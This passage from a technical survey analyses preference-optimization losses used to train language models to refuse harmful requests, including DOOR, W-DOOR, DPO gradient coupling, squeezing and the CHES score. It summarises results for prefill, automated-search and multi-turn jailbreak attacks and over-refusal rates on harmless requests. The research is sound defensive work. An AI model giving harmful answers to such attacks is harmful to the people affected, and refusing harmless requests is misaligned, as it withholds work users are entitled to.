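Zhao and colleagues abandon the shared pair weight. Their loss, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), has one term that makes the refusal more probable and another that makes the harmful answer less so. Write

h = log π(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)

for the change, in nats, in the harmful answer's log-probability since training began. The loss on one pair is

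L = −log π(y⁺ | x) − (2/β) log σ(−βh).

The refusal term is the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues insert a random-length opening of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learns to stop even after it has started to comply. The other term comes from Negative Preference Optimization, a method for making a model forget material.

To find the gradient, start with the second term. The derivative of log σ(−βh) with respect to h is −βσ(βh), and multiplying by −2/β gives 2σ(βh). A training step therefore follows

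∇log π(y⁺ | x) − 2σ(βh) ∇log π(y⁻ | x).

The coefficient on the refusal is always 1. The coefficient on the harmful answer also starts at 1, because h is initially 0 and 2σ(0) = 1, and it shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. Zhao and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 when they print this gradient, which would make the second coefficient start at one half, but the factor follows from the loss they define.

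With the missing factor restored, one of Zhao and colleagues' arguments holds only for later training. The gradient of a log-probability includes a term that lowers the logits of all responses, each in proportion to its probability. They argue that DOOR retains some of this general reduction, which cancels in DPO, and that it should help on unfamiliar requests. In their version, this reduction is at half strength from the first step. With the factor restored, its strength is 1 − 2σ(βh), which is zero at the start and grows only as the harmful answer becomes less likely. With their β of 0.5, it reaches 0.76 once that answer's log-probability has fallen by 4 nats.

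DOOR's refusal term can keep training the model to refuse after DPO has nearly stopped. Suppose a 20-token refusal has a log-probability of −65 under the reference model, and a compliant answer has −45. Training raises the refusal to −60 and lowers the compliant answer to −55. The relative gain is again 15 nats, so at β = 0.5 DPO's weight is about 0.0006, while DOOR's coefficient on the refusal is still 1. The model is still very unlikely to write the refusal, because its tokens have an average probability (a geometric mean) of only 0.05.

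Zhao and colleagues describe this as a learning rate that never declines. That is true of the coefficient, but the whole update still shrinks as the model learns the refusal. When every token in the refusal has reached a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient on each token's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01, and the refusal as a whole has a probability of 82%. Training on the refusal therefore slows once the model is likely to produce those words, regardless of its margin over the reference model.

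DOOR's penalty on the harmful answer is still measured relative to the reference model. In the example, the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats and its coefficient has dropped to 0.013, although the answer is still more probable than the refusal. DOOR depends on the refusal term to make the refusal the more probable of the two.

Zhao and colleagues could afford cross entropy's vulnerability to wrong labels because they had checked every response pair by hand.

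*W-DOOR* gives each token of the refusal a weight. The weight is the token's probability under a model already trained with DPO, divided by its probability under the reference model, all raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 5, as in the paper, a token that DPO made ten times as likely gets a weight of 1.6, and one that DPO made a tenth as likely gets 0.63. The weights tend to emphasise words such as "cannot" that turn an answer into a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that changing τ or the exact formula made little difference to the results.

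### What DOOR and W-DOOR achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and 400 ordinary instructions with good answers. They weighted the loss on the ordinary instructions at 0.8 and the loss on the harmful requests at 0.2.

They then measured how often several kinds of attack got a harmful answer. One kind supplies the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Two others use automated search to reword or extend the request, and the table averages their results. The last builds up to the request over several turns. HellaSwag tests common-sense reasoning. The final column gives the share of harmless requests from XSTest that the model declined. All figures are percentages.

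| Model | Training | Harmful opening | Automated search | Several turns | HellaSwag accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 54.7 | 25.3 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| | Cross entropy on refusals | 7.1 | 14.0 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| | DPO | 21.0 | 13.6 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| | DOOR | 5.5 | 9.4 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| | W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.1 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |
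| Gemma-2-2B | None | 34.6 | 14.4 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
| | Cross entropy on refusals | 1.0 | 8.8 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| | DPO | 6.0 | 9.8 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| | DOOR | 0.9 | 6.1 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 40.7 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 6.2 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 44.0 |

Plain cross entropy, trained on the same refusals after harmful openings, did far better than DPO against such openings and nearly as well as DOOR. Sustained training on the refusal therefore accounts for most of DOOR's improvement over DPO there. The penalty on the harmful answer seems to matter more against automated search, where DPO and plain cross entropy were about equal and DOOR beat both.

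The multi-turn results are weak for every method. Llama's test had 94 conversations and Gemma's had only 68, so W-DOOR's 7.4-point lead over DPO on Llama is a difference of seven conversations. A public version of Llama-3-8B whose developers had altered its internal representations of harmful content scored 21.3% on the Llama test, less than half W-DOOR's rate, though it was trained on different data.

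W-DOOR made both models refuse about 2 to 3 percentage points more harmless requests, while DOOR slightly reduced the rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the openings they added were too short to contain anything harmful, so the model learned to switch to a refusal in the wrong places. The reported rates are identical for both models, at 40.7% with DOOR and 44.0% with W-DOOR, which may be a copying error. Longer training did not make over-refusal worse. In the Gemma runs, most of the safety gain came in the first of ten passes through the data, and under W-DOOR both over-refusal and successful attacks kept falling after that. With DPO, the model lost more of its general ability as training continued.

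The experiment may understate how well DPO can perform. With β at 0.5, DPO's gradient weight fades once the preference margin grows by a few nats, and ten passes over 400 pairs leave plenty of time for that to happen. Zhao and colleagues used the same β throughout, so their results don't show how much of the gap a β of 0.1 would have closed. They also designed the automated and multi-turn attacks against the original models and reused them on the trained ones. Attacks designed against a DOOR model might succeed more often.

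Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability of the training refusals after a harmful opening. On average, DPO made the refusals' tokens less probable than they were in the original model. Premature satisfaction alone cannot explain this drop, because a shrinking gradient weight would stop a refusal from gaining probability but would not make it lose any.

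## The case that coupled updates lower the chosen response's probability

A shrinking pair weight cannot explain why DPO made the refusals in Zhao and colleagues' training data less probable. A third group of researchers therefore studies the direction of the update, and how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's.

### One step on one pair

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. With learning rate η, a DPO step moves the parameters by

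ηβ(1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻).

If the step is small, the change in a log-probability is roughly the inner product of its own gradient with this movement. (The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when they point in broadly similar directions.) This gives

- change in the chosen log-probability: ηβ(1 − p)(‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)
- change in the rejected log-probability: ηβ(1 − p)(⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

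The change in each response's probability depends on the other response's gradient. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this *gradient entanglement*, or *coupling* for short. The chosen response loses probability whenever the inner product of the two gradients is larger than ‖g⁺‖², the squared norm of the chosen response's gradient.

The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. The inner product of g⁺ and g⁻ cannot exceed both squared norms, so a small step never lowers the chosen response's probability while raising the rejected one's. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that the rejected gradient often had the larger norm, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall. When they trained Mistral-7B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, both log-probabilities tended to decrease.

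### Two coefficients and a band

DPO multiplies g⁺ and g⁻ by the same number, but other losses need not. Chen, Wu and colleagues show that any loss computed from the two log-probabilities moves the parameters along

c⁺g⁺ − c⁻g⁻,

where the coefficients c⁺ and c⁻ come from the slopes of the loss. If training is treated as a continuous flow, the log-probabilities change at these rates:

- chosen: c⁺‖g⁺‖² − c⁻⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩
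- rejected: c⁺⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − c⁻‖g⁻‖²

Suppose that ‖g⁺‖² = 1, ‖g⁻‖² = 4 and the inner product is 1.2. The table holds c⁻ at 1 and varies c⁺.

| Ratio c⁺/c⁻ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −2.80 | +2.60 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −2.56 | +2.56 |
| 2 | +0.80 | −1.60 | +2.40 |
| 3.33 | +2.13 | 0 | +2.13 |
| 5 | +3.80 | +2.00 | +1.80 |

With equal coefficients, as in DPO, the chosen response's probability falls while the margin grows faster than in any other row. The ratio of the chosen coefficient to the rejected one must be at least 1.2 to keep the chosen response's probability from falling, and at most 3.33 to keep the rejected response's from rising. Chen, Wu and colleagues call this interval the *disentanglement band*. In general it runs from ρ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖ to ‖g⁻‖/(ρ‖g⁺‖), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, here 0.6. As ρ approaches 1, the band narrows to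 a point. If ρ is zero or negative, any positive ratio meets both conditions.

DPO and IPO keep the ratio at 1. In SimPO, it equals the rejected response's length divided by the chosen response's length, so a 20-token refusal gets ten times the coefficient of the 200-token compliant answer it is preferred to. That ratio may be too high. If the gradients of individual tokens were equally long and mostly unrelated, the compliant answer's gradient would be only about 3.2 times as long as the refusal's, and with ρ = 0.6 the band would end at 5.3. SimPO's ratio of 10 is above that, so it would make both the refusal and the compliant answer more probable.

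CPO drifts the same way. It uses a DPO-like loss without a reference model and adds a constant push on the chosen response. The weight shared by both responses shrinks as the margin grows, but the constant push stays the same, so the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's keeps rising. In Chen, Wu and colleagues' runs, this ratio often reached or exceeded the upper edge of the band.

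DIL-BCE, a loss with separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses, corrects the ratio of their coefficients during training. Both coefficients start at one half, and each then depends only on how far its own response's log-probability has moved from the reference. If the chosen response has lost 0.1 nats and the rejected one 1.4, the coefficients are 0.52 and 0.20, and their ratio has risen from 1 to about 2.7, well inside the example's band. In the Mistral-7B runs, the ratio stayed inside the band after a short initial phase.

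DOOR, Zhao and colleagues' loss for refusals, has coefficients of 1 and 2σ(βh), so it too starts at a ratio of 1. With their β of 0.5 and the gradients in the example, the refusal would lose probability at first, then begin to gain once the harmful answer had fallen by 0.7 nats. At 3.5 nats the ratio would reach 3.33, and training on the refusal would keep the harmful answer from falling further. In practice the gradients change as the model learns, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they point to a risk that chat benchmarks would not reveal, which is that when two responses are coupled, a loss that keeps up the refusal's probability can also stop the harmful answer from becoming less likely.

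### What the pair weight can still do

Multiplying both coefficients by the same number does not change their ratio. At a tenth of the weight, the probability of the chosen response in the first row falls at a rate of 0.02 instead of 0.2. ROPO, FocalPO and HyPO all change the pair weight but keep the ratio at 1, so none of them can turn that decrease into an increase.

In a batch, pairs also affect one another's responses. Suppose the pair in the example, A, is batched with a second pair, B, which at full weight raises A's chosen response by 0.3. A's own update lowers that response by 0.2, so with equal weights it gains 0.1 overall. If B is a satisfied pair with a fifth of A's weight, it adds only 0.06, and A's chosen response loses 0.14.

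The weights therefore matter indirectly. When decisive refusal pairs lose weight, they stop offsetting other pairs' updates that lower the probability of refusals. Giving the decisive pairs more weight could reverse a fall in that probability without changing the ratio, provided that their updates carry over to the other refusals in the batch.

### Why the gradients overlap

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyse a model that chooses one token from M equally likely ones, training only its last layer. Raising one token's probability lowers the others', so the gradients of two different tokens have a negative inner product. In this case, DPO raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected one's. Competition between two tokens at the same position therefore does not cause the chosen response's probability to fall.

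The chosen response can lose probability on the words after the point where the two responses differ. Suppose the chosen response is "positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "negative sentiment". DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "positive" and lowers it after "negative". Because the contexts are so similar, each update also affects the probability of "sentiment" in the other context. The downward update outweighs the upward one if the model assigns "sentiment" a higher probability in the chosen response, because a token's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1. The chosen response loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

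Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. Training raised the chosen response's probability when each response was a single word. It lowered that probability when both responses also contained "sentiment", and lowered it further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". In a pair that shared more text, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those for some of the identical words were almost parallel.

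The experiment supports the role of shared words better than it supports the exact formula. In the two cases where the chosen response fell, the measured inner product was still small enough that the formula predicted a rise. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The other pairs may also have contributed, because the response chosen for a positive tweet is the rejected response for every negative one. (The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most fine-tuning uses optimisers such as AdamW that rescale each parameter's step.)

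Two refusals usually share more text than a refusal and a compliant answer do, so strong coupling is more likely in pairs where both responses are refusals. Razin and colleagues estimate the overlap from the model's internal representations, using a measure they call the CHES score.

### Does a rare response get a huge gradient?

Another explanation for the fall in the chosen response's probability is that DPO suppresses the rejected response much faster because its gradient divides by that response's probability. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, write DPO's gradient using the terms ∇π(y⁺)/π(y⁺) and ∇π(y⁻)/π(y⁻). They argue that the second becomes extremely large as π(y⁻) approaches zero. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, build on a similar analysis by Feng and colleagues. If the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the derivative of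 the loss with respect to the rejected probability is five times as large in magnitude as the derivative with respect to the chosen probability.

That derivative is correct, but training changes parameters, and a probability's own gradient contains the probability as a factor:

∇π(y⁻) = π(y⁻) ∇log π(y⁻).

The gradient of π(y⁻) is π(y⁻)∇log π(y⁻), so dividing by π(y⁻) leaves ∇log π(y⁻). For one token with probability q, the absolute values of this gradient's entries with respect to the logits sum to 2(1 − q), which never exceeds 2. The dispute over absolute error in image classifiers also depended on which variable the gradient was taken with respect to. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's gradients are balanced with respect to log-probabilities, and say that their method deliberately unbalances them.

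A smaller asymmetry does remain. In the earlier model with one logit per response, the two log-probabilities change, per unit of movement in the logits, by

- chosen: +1 − (P⁺ − P⁻)
- rejected: −1 − (P⁺ − P⁻)

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the two probabilities. At 0.10 and 0.02 the chosen response gains 0.92 and the rejected one loses 1.08, which is nowhere near five to one. At 0.90 and 0.02 the figures are 0.12 and 1.88. The imbalance appears because the chosen response has little left to gain. In a language model, whole responses have minute probabilities, but individual tokens often reach 0.9, so the effect operates token by token.

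Length can add to this effect, because the gradient for a long compliant answer is a sum over many more tokens than the gradient for a short refusal. The gradient stays bounded in both effects.

The loss in *InfoPO* can still help, for a different reason. It adds the rejected response's probability, divided by its reference probability, to ordinary cross entropy on the chosen response. Its coefficients are 1 for the chosen response and eʰ for the rejected one, where h is again the change in the rejected log-probability. The ratio of the first coefficient to the second therefore rises quickly as the rejected response becomes less likely. With the example's gradients, the ratio exceeds the top of the band once the rejected log-probability has fallen by 1.2 nats, a small drop for an answer that a developer wants the model never to give.

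### The squeezing effect

The coupling formulas describe only the two responses in a pair. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which includes joint work with Danica Sutherland, examines how negative updates affect all other responses. Lowering the probability of a response that is already improbable can concentrate probability on the most likely response. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*.

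This follows from the softmax. A step against a response with probability q lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − q and raises the logit of every other response in proportion to that response's probability, so the most likely of these gets the largest increase. The table shows one step of size 1 in a model with four possible replies to a harmful request.

| Reply | Before | After a step against the rare compliant answer | After a step against the common compliant answer |
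|---|---|---|---|
| Common compliant answer | 70% | 80% | 59% |
| Polite refusal | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| Curt refusal | 9.9% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| Rare compliant answer | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.11% |

Pushing down the rare answer frees less than a tenth of a percentage point of probability, but the common compliant answer gains ten points, almost all from the refusals.

If the polite refusal is the chosen response, a full DPO step in this small model would instead raise it to 40% and lower the common compliant answer to 52%. The push towards the refusal lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability, which cancels the boost from the negative half. In a language model, the cancellation is exact only while the two responses have the same preceding text. After the first word that differs, the negative push acts directly on the contexts along the rejected response, while the positive push reaches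 them only through shared parameters.

The squeezing effect is therefore a sound explanation of what a negative update does in isolation, but a less certain one of DPO. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to extending a result about single updates to whole training runs, where the positive half of each update also keeps changing the model.

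### Rebalancing whole responses

Chen, Wu and colleagues propose *reward calibration*, which moves the ratio to the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, or 2 in the example. The method takes the square root of the factor by which the ratio must change, then multiplies the chosen coefficient by it and divides the rejected one by it. DPO's equal coefficients therefore become 1.41 and 0.71 times their original size. The chosen response's log-probability then rises at a rate of 0.57, the rejected response's falls at 1.13, and the margin grows at 1.70 instead of 2.60. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues had suggested the same ratio in 2024, by dividing each response's gradient by the gradient's norm.

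Measuring the full gradients for every pair would take a lot of compute, so reward calibration uses only those of the output layer or the last adapter layers. The correction adds less than half an hour to an 11-hour Mistral run. Reward calibration also smooths the ratios with a running average over training steps, so successive pairs share much of the same correction. But if a safety dataset mixes pairs of a short refusal and a long answer with pairs of similar refusals, the two kinds would probably need quite different ratios.

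After training on the UltraFeedback chat data, the calibrated DPO version of Mistral-7B averaged 36.4% on six capability benchmarks, against 24.3% without calibration. Most of this gain reflects a failed run of the uncalibrated model, which scored near chance on two multiple-choice tests. Its scores on three of the six benchmarks were also identical to those of another failed model trained with a different loss. The other twelve Mistral models, with and without calibration, all averaged between 35.9% and 36.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration raised DPO's average by half a point. Pythia-2.8B provides better evidence for calibration. With DeepSeek V3.2 as judge, the calibrated DPO model had a 71% win rate against its baseline. Calibration may thus help protect against failed runs. These tests measured capability and chat quality, not refusals.

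AdaDPO leaves the rejected coefficient alone and multiplies the chosen one by a ratio of probabilities. In the version that Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues tested, the multiplier compares how much the two responses have gained per token since the reference, with a ceiling of 2. For a 20-token refusal that has gained 2 nats and a 200-token answer that has lost 13, it is

exp(2/20 + 13/200) ≈ 1.18.

The multiplier is 1 at the first step, so AdaDPO starts out identical to DPO. If the model has moved towards the rejected response, the multiplier is below 1, and the chosen response gets a smaller coefficient when a larger one would help most. AdaDPO mainly maintains the gradient on responses the model is already learning.

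Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and AdaDPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and β. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of them, and its best score was 48.3% against DPO's 46.4%. That gap is about the size of the standard error, so the 13 out of 16 is the stronger result. AdaDPO's raw win rate was higher in only nine combinations, and on Arena-Hard DPO's best model was slightly ahead, at 42.9% against 41.5%. Chen and colleagues leave open whether AdaDPO prevents likelihood displacement.

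### Weakening only some of the negative push

If squeezing comes from lowering the probability of responses that are already improbable, a loss could reduce it by weakening the update once a response is improbable enough. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche, 2026) adds a gate that weakens the update against a rejected response according to its current probability and leaves ordinary updates largely unchanged. Across four model architectures and two preference datasets, the gate reduced squeezing and made chosen responses more likely. Mouiche also reports that some smaller models with the gate improved the chosen response more than larger models without it.

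A higher chosen likelihood is close to what the gate produces by design, since a smaller c⁻ raises the ratio, so it is weaker evidence that the model behaves better. For refusal training, much depends on how the gate identifies improbable responses. A 200-token compliant answer can have a log-probability of −70 nats even when its tokens have an average probability of 0.70, so a gate based on the whole response might stop suppressing text that is quite probable token by token.

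Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, avoid this problem in vision-language models by using the average log-probability per token. They argue that DPO's own weight shrinks too slowly to prevent squeezing, because a pair with p between 0.8 and 0.99 still lowers the probability of a rejected response that may already be improbable. On COCO images, their method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, against 136.9 for DPO. The method also changed the earlier supervised training, so the new weight accounts for only part of the gain, although they report that it contributed the most.

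This argument conflicts with the one for continued pressure. At β = 0.1, a pair with p = 0.9 has gained only 22 nats, so a refusal that started more than 22 nats behind the compliant answer is still less probable than that answer. In that case, easing the downward push on the compliant answer is safe only if the upward push on the refusal continues.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, act on the overlap itself, one token at a time. Before training, they take the gradient of each token in a rejected response and compute its inner product with the gradient of the paired chosen response, and with the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score s. The token's weight in the loss is

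σ(−s / the largest |s| in that response).

A token whose removal would hurt chosen responses gets a low weight, and one that conflicts with them gets a high weight. The formula keeps the weights between 0.27 and 0.73, with 0.5 for an unrelated token, so GAW-PO also weakens the negative push overall. In the worked example, halving every rejected token's contribution would bring the ratio to 2, which is enough to stop the chosen response's probability from falling. To check for this effect, Dutulescu and colleagues tried uniform and random weights with the same average. Both did worse than gradient-based weights, so which tokens the method spares evidently matters too.

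They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. At β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, and DPO averaged 41.0%. The difference was far larger when a smaller β let the models move further from the reference model. DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and had lost almost all its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO had its best average, 47.8%. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run.

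This is the strongest result for the coupling view because it includes a control for the overall size of the negative push. It concerns rejected answers that contain a lot of correct work, such as a mathematical solution with one wrong step. But a detailed answer to a harmful request may contain little that is useful in a refusal, so the method would have less to protect.

### What negative updates contribute

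Wang, Wang and colleagues give developers a reason to be cautious about pushing down rejected responses less throughout training, even though doing so could reduce the collateral damage. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on UltraFeedback and used the finished models' responses to new prompts as *endpoints*. At earlier checkpoints, they measured whether the positive and negative halves of the update each moved the model towards or away from those endpoints.

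On new prompts of the kind used in training, the positive half accounted for most of Pythia's movement towards its endpoints. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, which the models had not trained on, the positive half moved Pythia towards its endpoints early in training while the negative half moved it away, and these effects later reversed. Qwen changed similarly, with the negative half helping consistently only late in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that negative updates may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

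The endpoints are whatever the final model wrote, good or bad, so moving towards them doesn't prove that the model improved. An ablation addresses this by measuring win rate. Removing the negative half early in training lowered the win rate, even though that half was pushing the model away from the endpoints at that stage. Removing the positive half late in training also lowered it. The researchers conclude that each half restrains the other when it appears to be working against the result.

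They also tested a schedule that multiplies the positive half by 2(1 − λ) and the negative half by 2λ, with λ rising during training. The ratio of the coefficients is (1 − λ)/λ. With the worked example's gradients, this ratio is inside the band only while λ is between 0.23 and 0.45, and the chosen response's probability falls once λ is above 0.45. Averaged over three runs, Pythia, Qwen and Llama-3-8B models trained on this schedule still had higher AlpacaEval win rates than those trained with standard DPO. Answers can apparently improve, at least on chat, even when the chosen response's probability falls late in training.

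The schedule is hard to reconcile with the ablation, because it starts by favouring the positive half, and removing the negative half at that stage did harm. The gradual change or the doubled coefficients may explain the difference. Neither experiment involved harmful requests, so it is still unknown whether lowering the probability of compliant answers helps a model refuse requests unlike those in its training data.

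## Where probability goes when a model is trained to refuse

A refusal can lose probability without harming safety if another refusal gains it. Razin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) call likelihood displacement *benign* when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one. They call it *catastrophic* when those responses are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite, as compliance does when the chosen response is a refusal.

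If DPO fails because of how it weights pairs, a different weight curve should change where probability goes on the same data. If instead the pairs themselves are the cause, the same loss should be safe on some pairs and harmful on others.

### A model with three words

Before predicting each token, a language model computes a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector (or unembedding), and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state.

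Suppose a model's vocabulary has three words, with output vectors (1, 1) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". After a harmful request, its hidden state is (0, 3). The logits are then 3, 3 and 0, so the model answers "No" 49% of the time, "Never" 49% and "Yes" 2%. A developer trains it to prefer "No" to "Never". For simplicity, assume that training changes only the hidden state.

The policy margin is the inner product of the hidden state with the difference between the two output vectors, (1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−1, 0). Every training step therefore moves the hidden state to the left, and the vector for "Yes" also points left.

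| Hidden state | Lead of "No" over "Never" | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO's weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 nats | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.50 |
| (−1, 3) | 1 nat | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.48 |
| (−2, 3) | 2 nats | 26% | 4% | 71% | 0.45 |
| (−3, 3) | 3 nats | 5% | 0.2% | 95% | 0.43 |

By the last row, the model has learned to prefer "No" to "Never", as the pair taught, and "No" is now 20 times as probable. But the model also says "Yes" 95% of the time. The gradient weight doesn't reveal this problem, since it has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.43. The other losses would also still be widening the gap between "No" and "Never", because at this β IPO's target is 5 nats from the start and the hinge loss stops at 10.

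Suppose the same model is instead trained on a decisive pair, with "No" preferred to "Yes". The difference between the output vectors is (2, 1), and a gain of 3 nats moves the hidden state to (1.2, 3.6). The probability of "No" falls again, from 49% to 23%, but this time it moves to "Never", which rises to 77%. "Yes" drops to 0.06%. The displacement is benign, and DPO's weight is 0.43, the same as before.

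The weight determines how far the hidden state moves in the direction set by the pair. A smaller weight would slow this movement, and a much larger β would stop it sooner. With β = 3, for example, the weight would fall to 0.05 after a gain of 1 nat. That would limit the damage from the first pair to a 21% chance of "Yes", but it would also cut short the useful training on the second pair.

### What happens to single tokens in theory

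Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one prompt and one-token responses. Write W⁺ and W⁻ for the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. The log-probability of any other token z then changes at a rate proportional to

⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩ + a term that is the same for every z.

Tokens whose vectors point along W⁺ − W⁻ gain the most probability. The chosen token tends to do worse when W⁺ and W⁻ have a large inner product, and when tokens that are already probable have vectors that align with W⁺ − W⁻.

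Output vectors tend to encode meaning, so subtracting the vectors of two words that mean nearly the same thing can cancel much of the meaning they share. What is left may have little to do with the chosen word. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and a component of length 3.14 perpendicular to it.

None of this happens unless the hidden state changes. Razin and colleagues also prove that if the hidden state is fixed and only the output vectors train, the chosen token never loses probability. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained only the last layer in their analysis, which is why they found that competition between two tokens at the same position does no harm. The proof is also evidence against the squeezing effect as a full explanation of displacement, because that effect came from a model with a fixed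 hidden state, where the push towards the chosen token cancels the effect.

The two accounts also predict that different outputs will gain the most probability. In Ren's squeezing effect, the output that was already most likely gains the most, whereas in the three-word model it is "Yes", which began as the least likely. A derivation in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) allows both outcomes, because in it the flow of probability depends on the initial probabilities and on how similar the gradients are.

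### "No", "Never" and "Yes" in real models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues asked three models whether they would say a given statement, such as one saying that the end justifies the means. They first fine-tuned each model briefly to answer in one word. They then ran 100 steps of DPO (β = 0.1) on a single prompt with one pair of one-word answers, and repeated this for ten prompts. They kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

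| Model | Preference taught | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |

In the last row, probability moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The answers in that pair had opposite meanings, like those in the toy model's decisive pair. Earlier explanations attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. These results rule out several of them, because displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers.

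The catastrophic cases look less alarming in the appendix's step-by-step figures. In OLMo, "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers after 5 steps in all eight stable runs, rising by 0.40 on average. By step 25 this shift had reversed, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. In Gemma after 5 steps, "yes" was a top gainer in two of ten runs, rising by 0.004, and "Yeah" was in one. In Llama, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" each appeared in one of five runs, and by step 25 "Sure" itself had risen by 0.85 on average. The falls in the table are also the largest between any two steps, so they can start from a peak that the chosen token reached during training.

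Only OLMo consistently shifted towards the opposite answer, and it later shifted back. With IPO, at a tenth of the learning rate, OLMo followed the same pattern more slowly. "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25 and was no longer among the top gainers by step 100. The toy model can't shift back because it has no other way to refuse.

### The CHES score

Real refusals are sentences, and each token in them has its own hidden state. The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the output vectors is a sum over its tokens, where each term combines the hidden state with the error in the model's prediction. The inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients is then a sum over every pair of positions:

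α × ⟨hidden state in the chosen response, hidden state in the rejected response⟩.

The coefficient α compares the prediction errors at the two positions. It lies between −2 and 2, and it is positive when the errors point the same way, as they do when both responses are about to use the same word. Razin and colleagues found that about 69% of these coefficients were positive across three models and two chat datasets. They replaced them all with 1, which leaves the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score:

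CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses. The formula has the same structure as the coupling condition, under which the probability of the chosen response falls when ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². Computing it takes only one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

To test the score, the researchers ranked pairs from two chat datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. In every model tested on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen responses gained log-probability. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden states predicted the losses.

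Response length complicates this result. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive in Llama-3-8B, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, and low-scoring pairs often had a longer chosen one. One of the lowest-scoring pairs contained a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token non-answer. The baselines did not include a simple comparison of lengths, which might have predicted part of the pattern.

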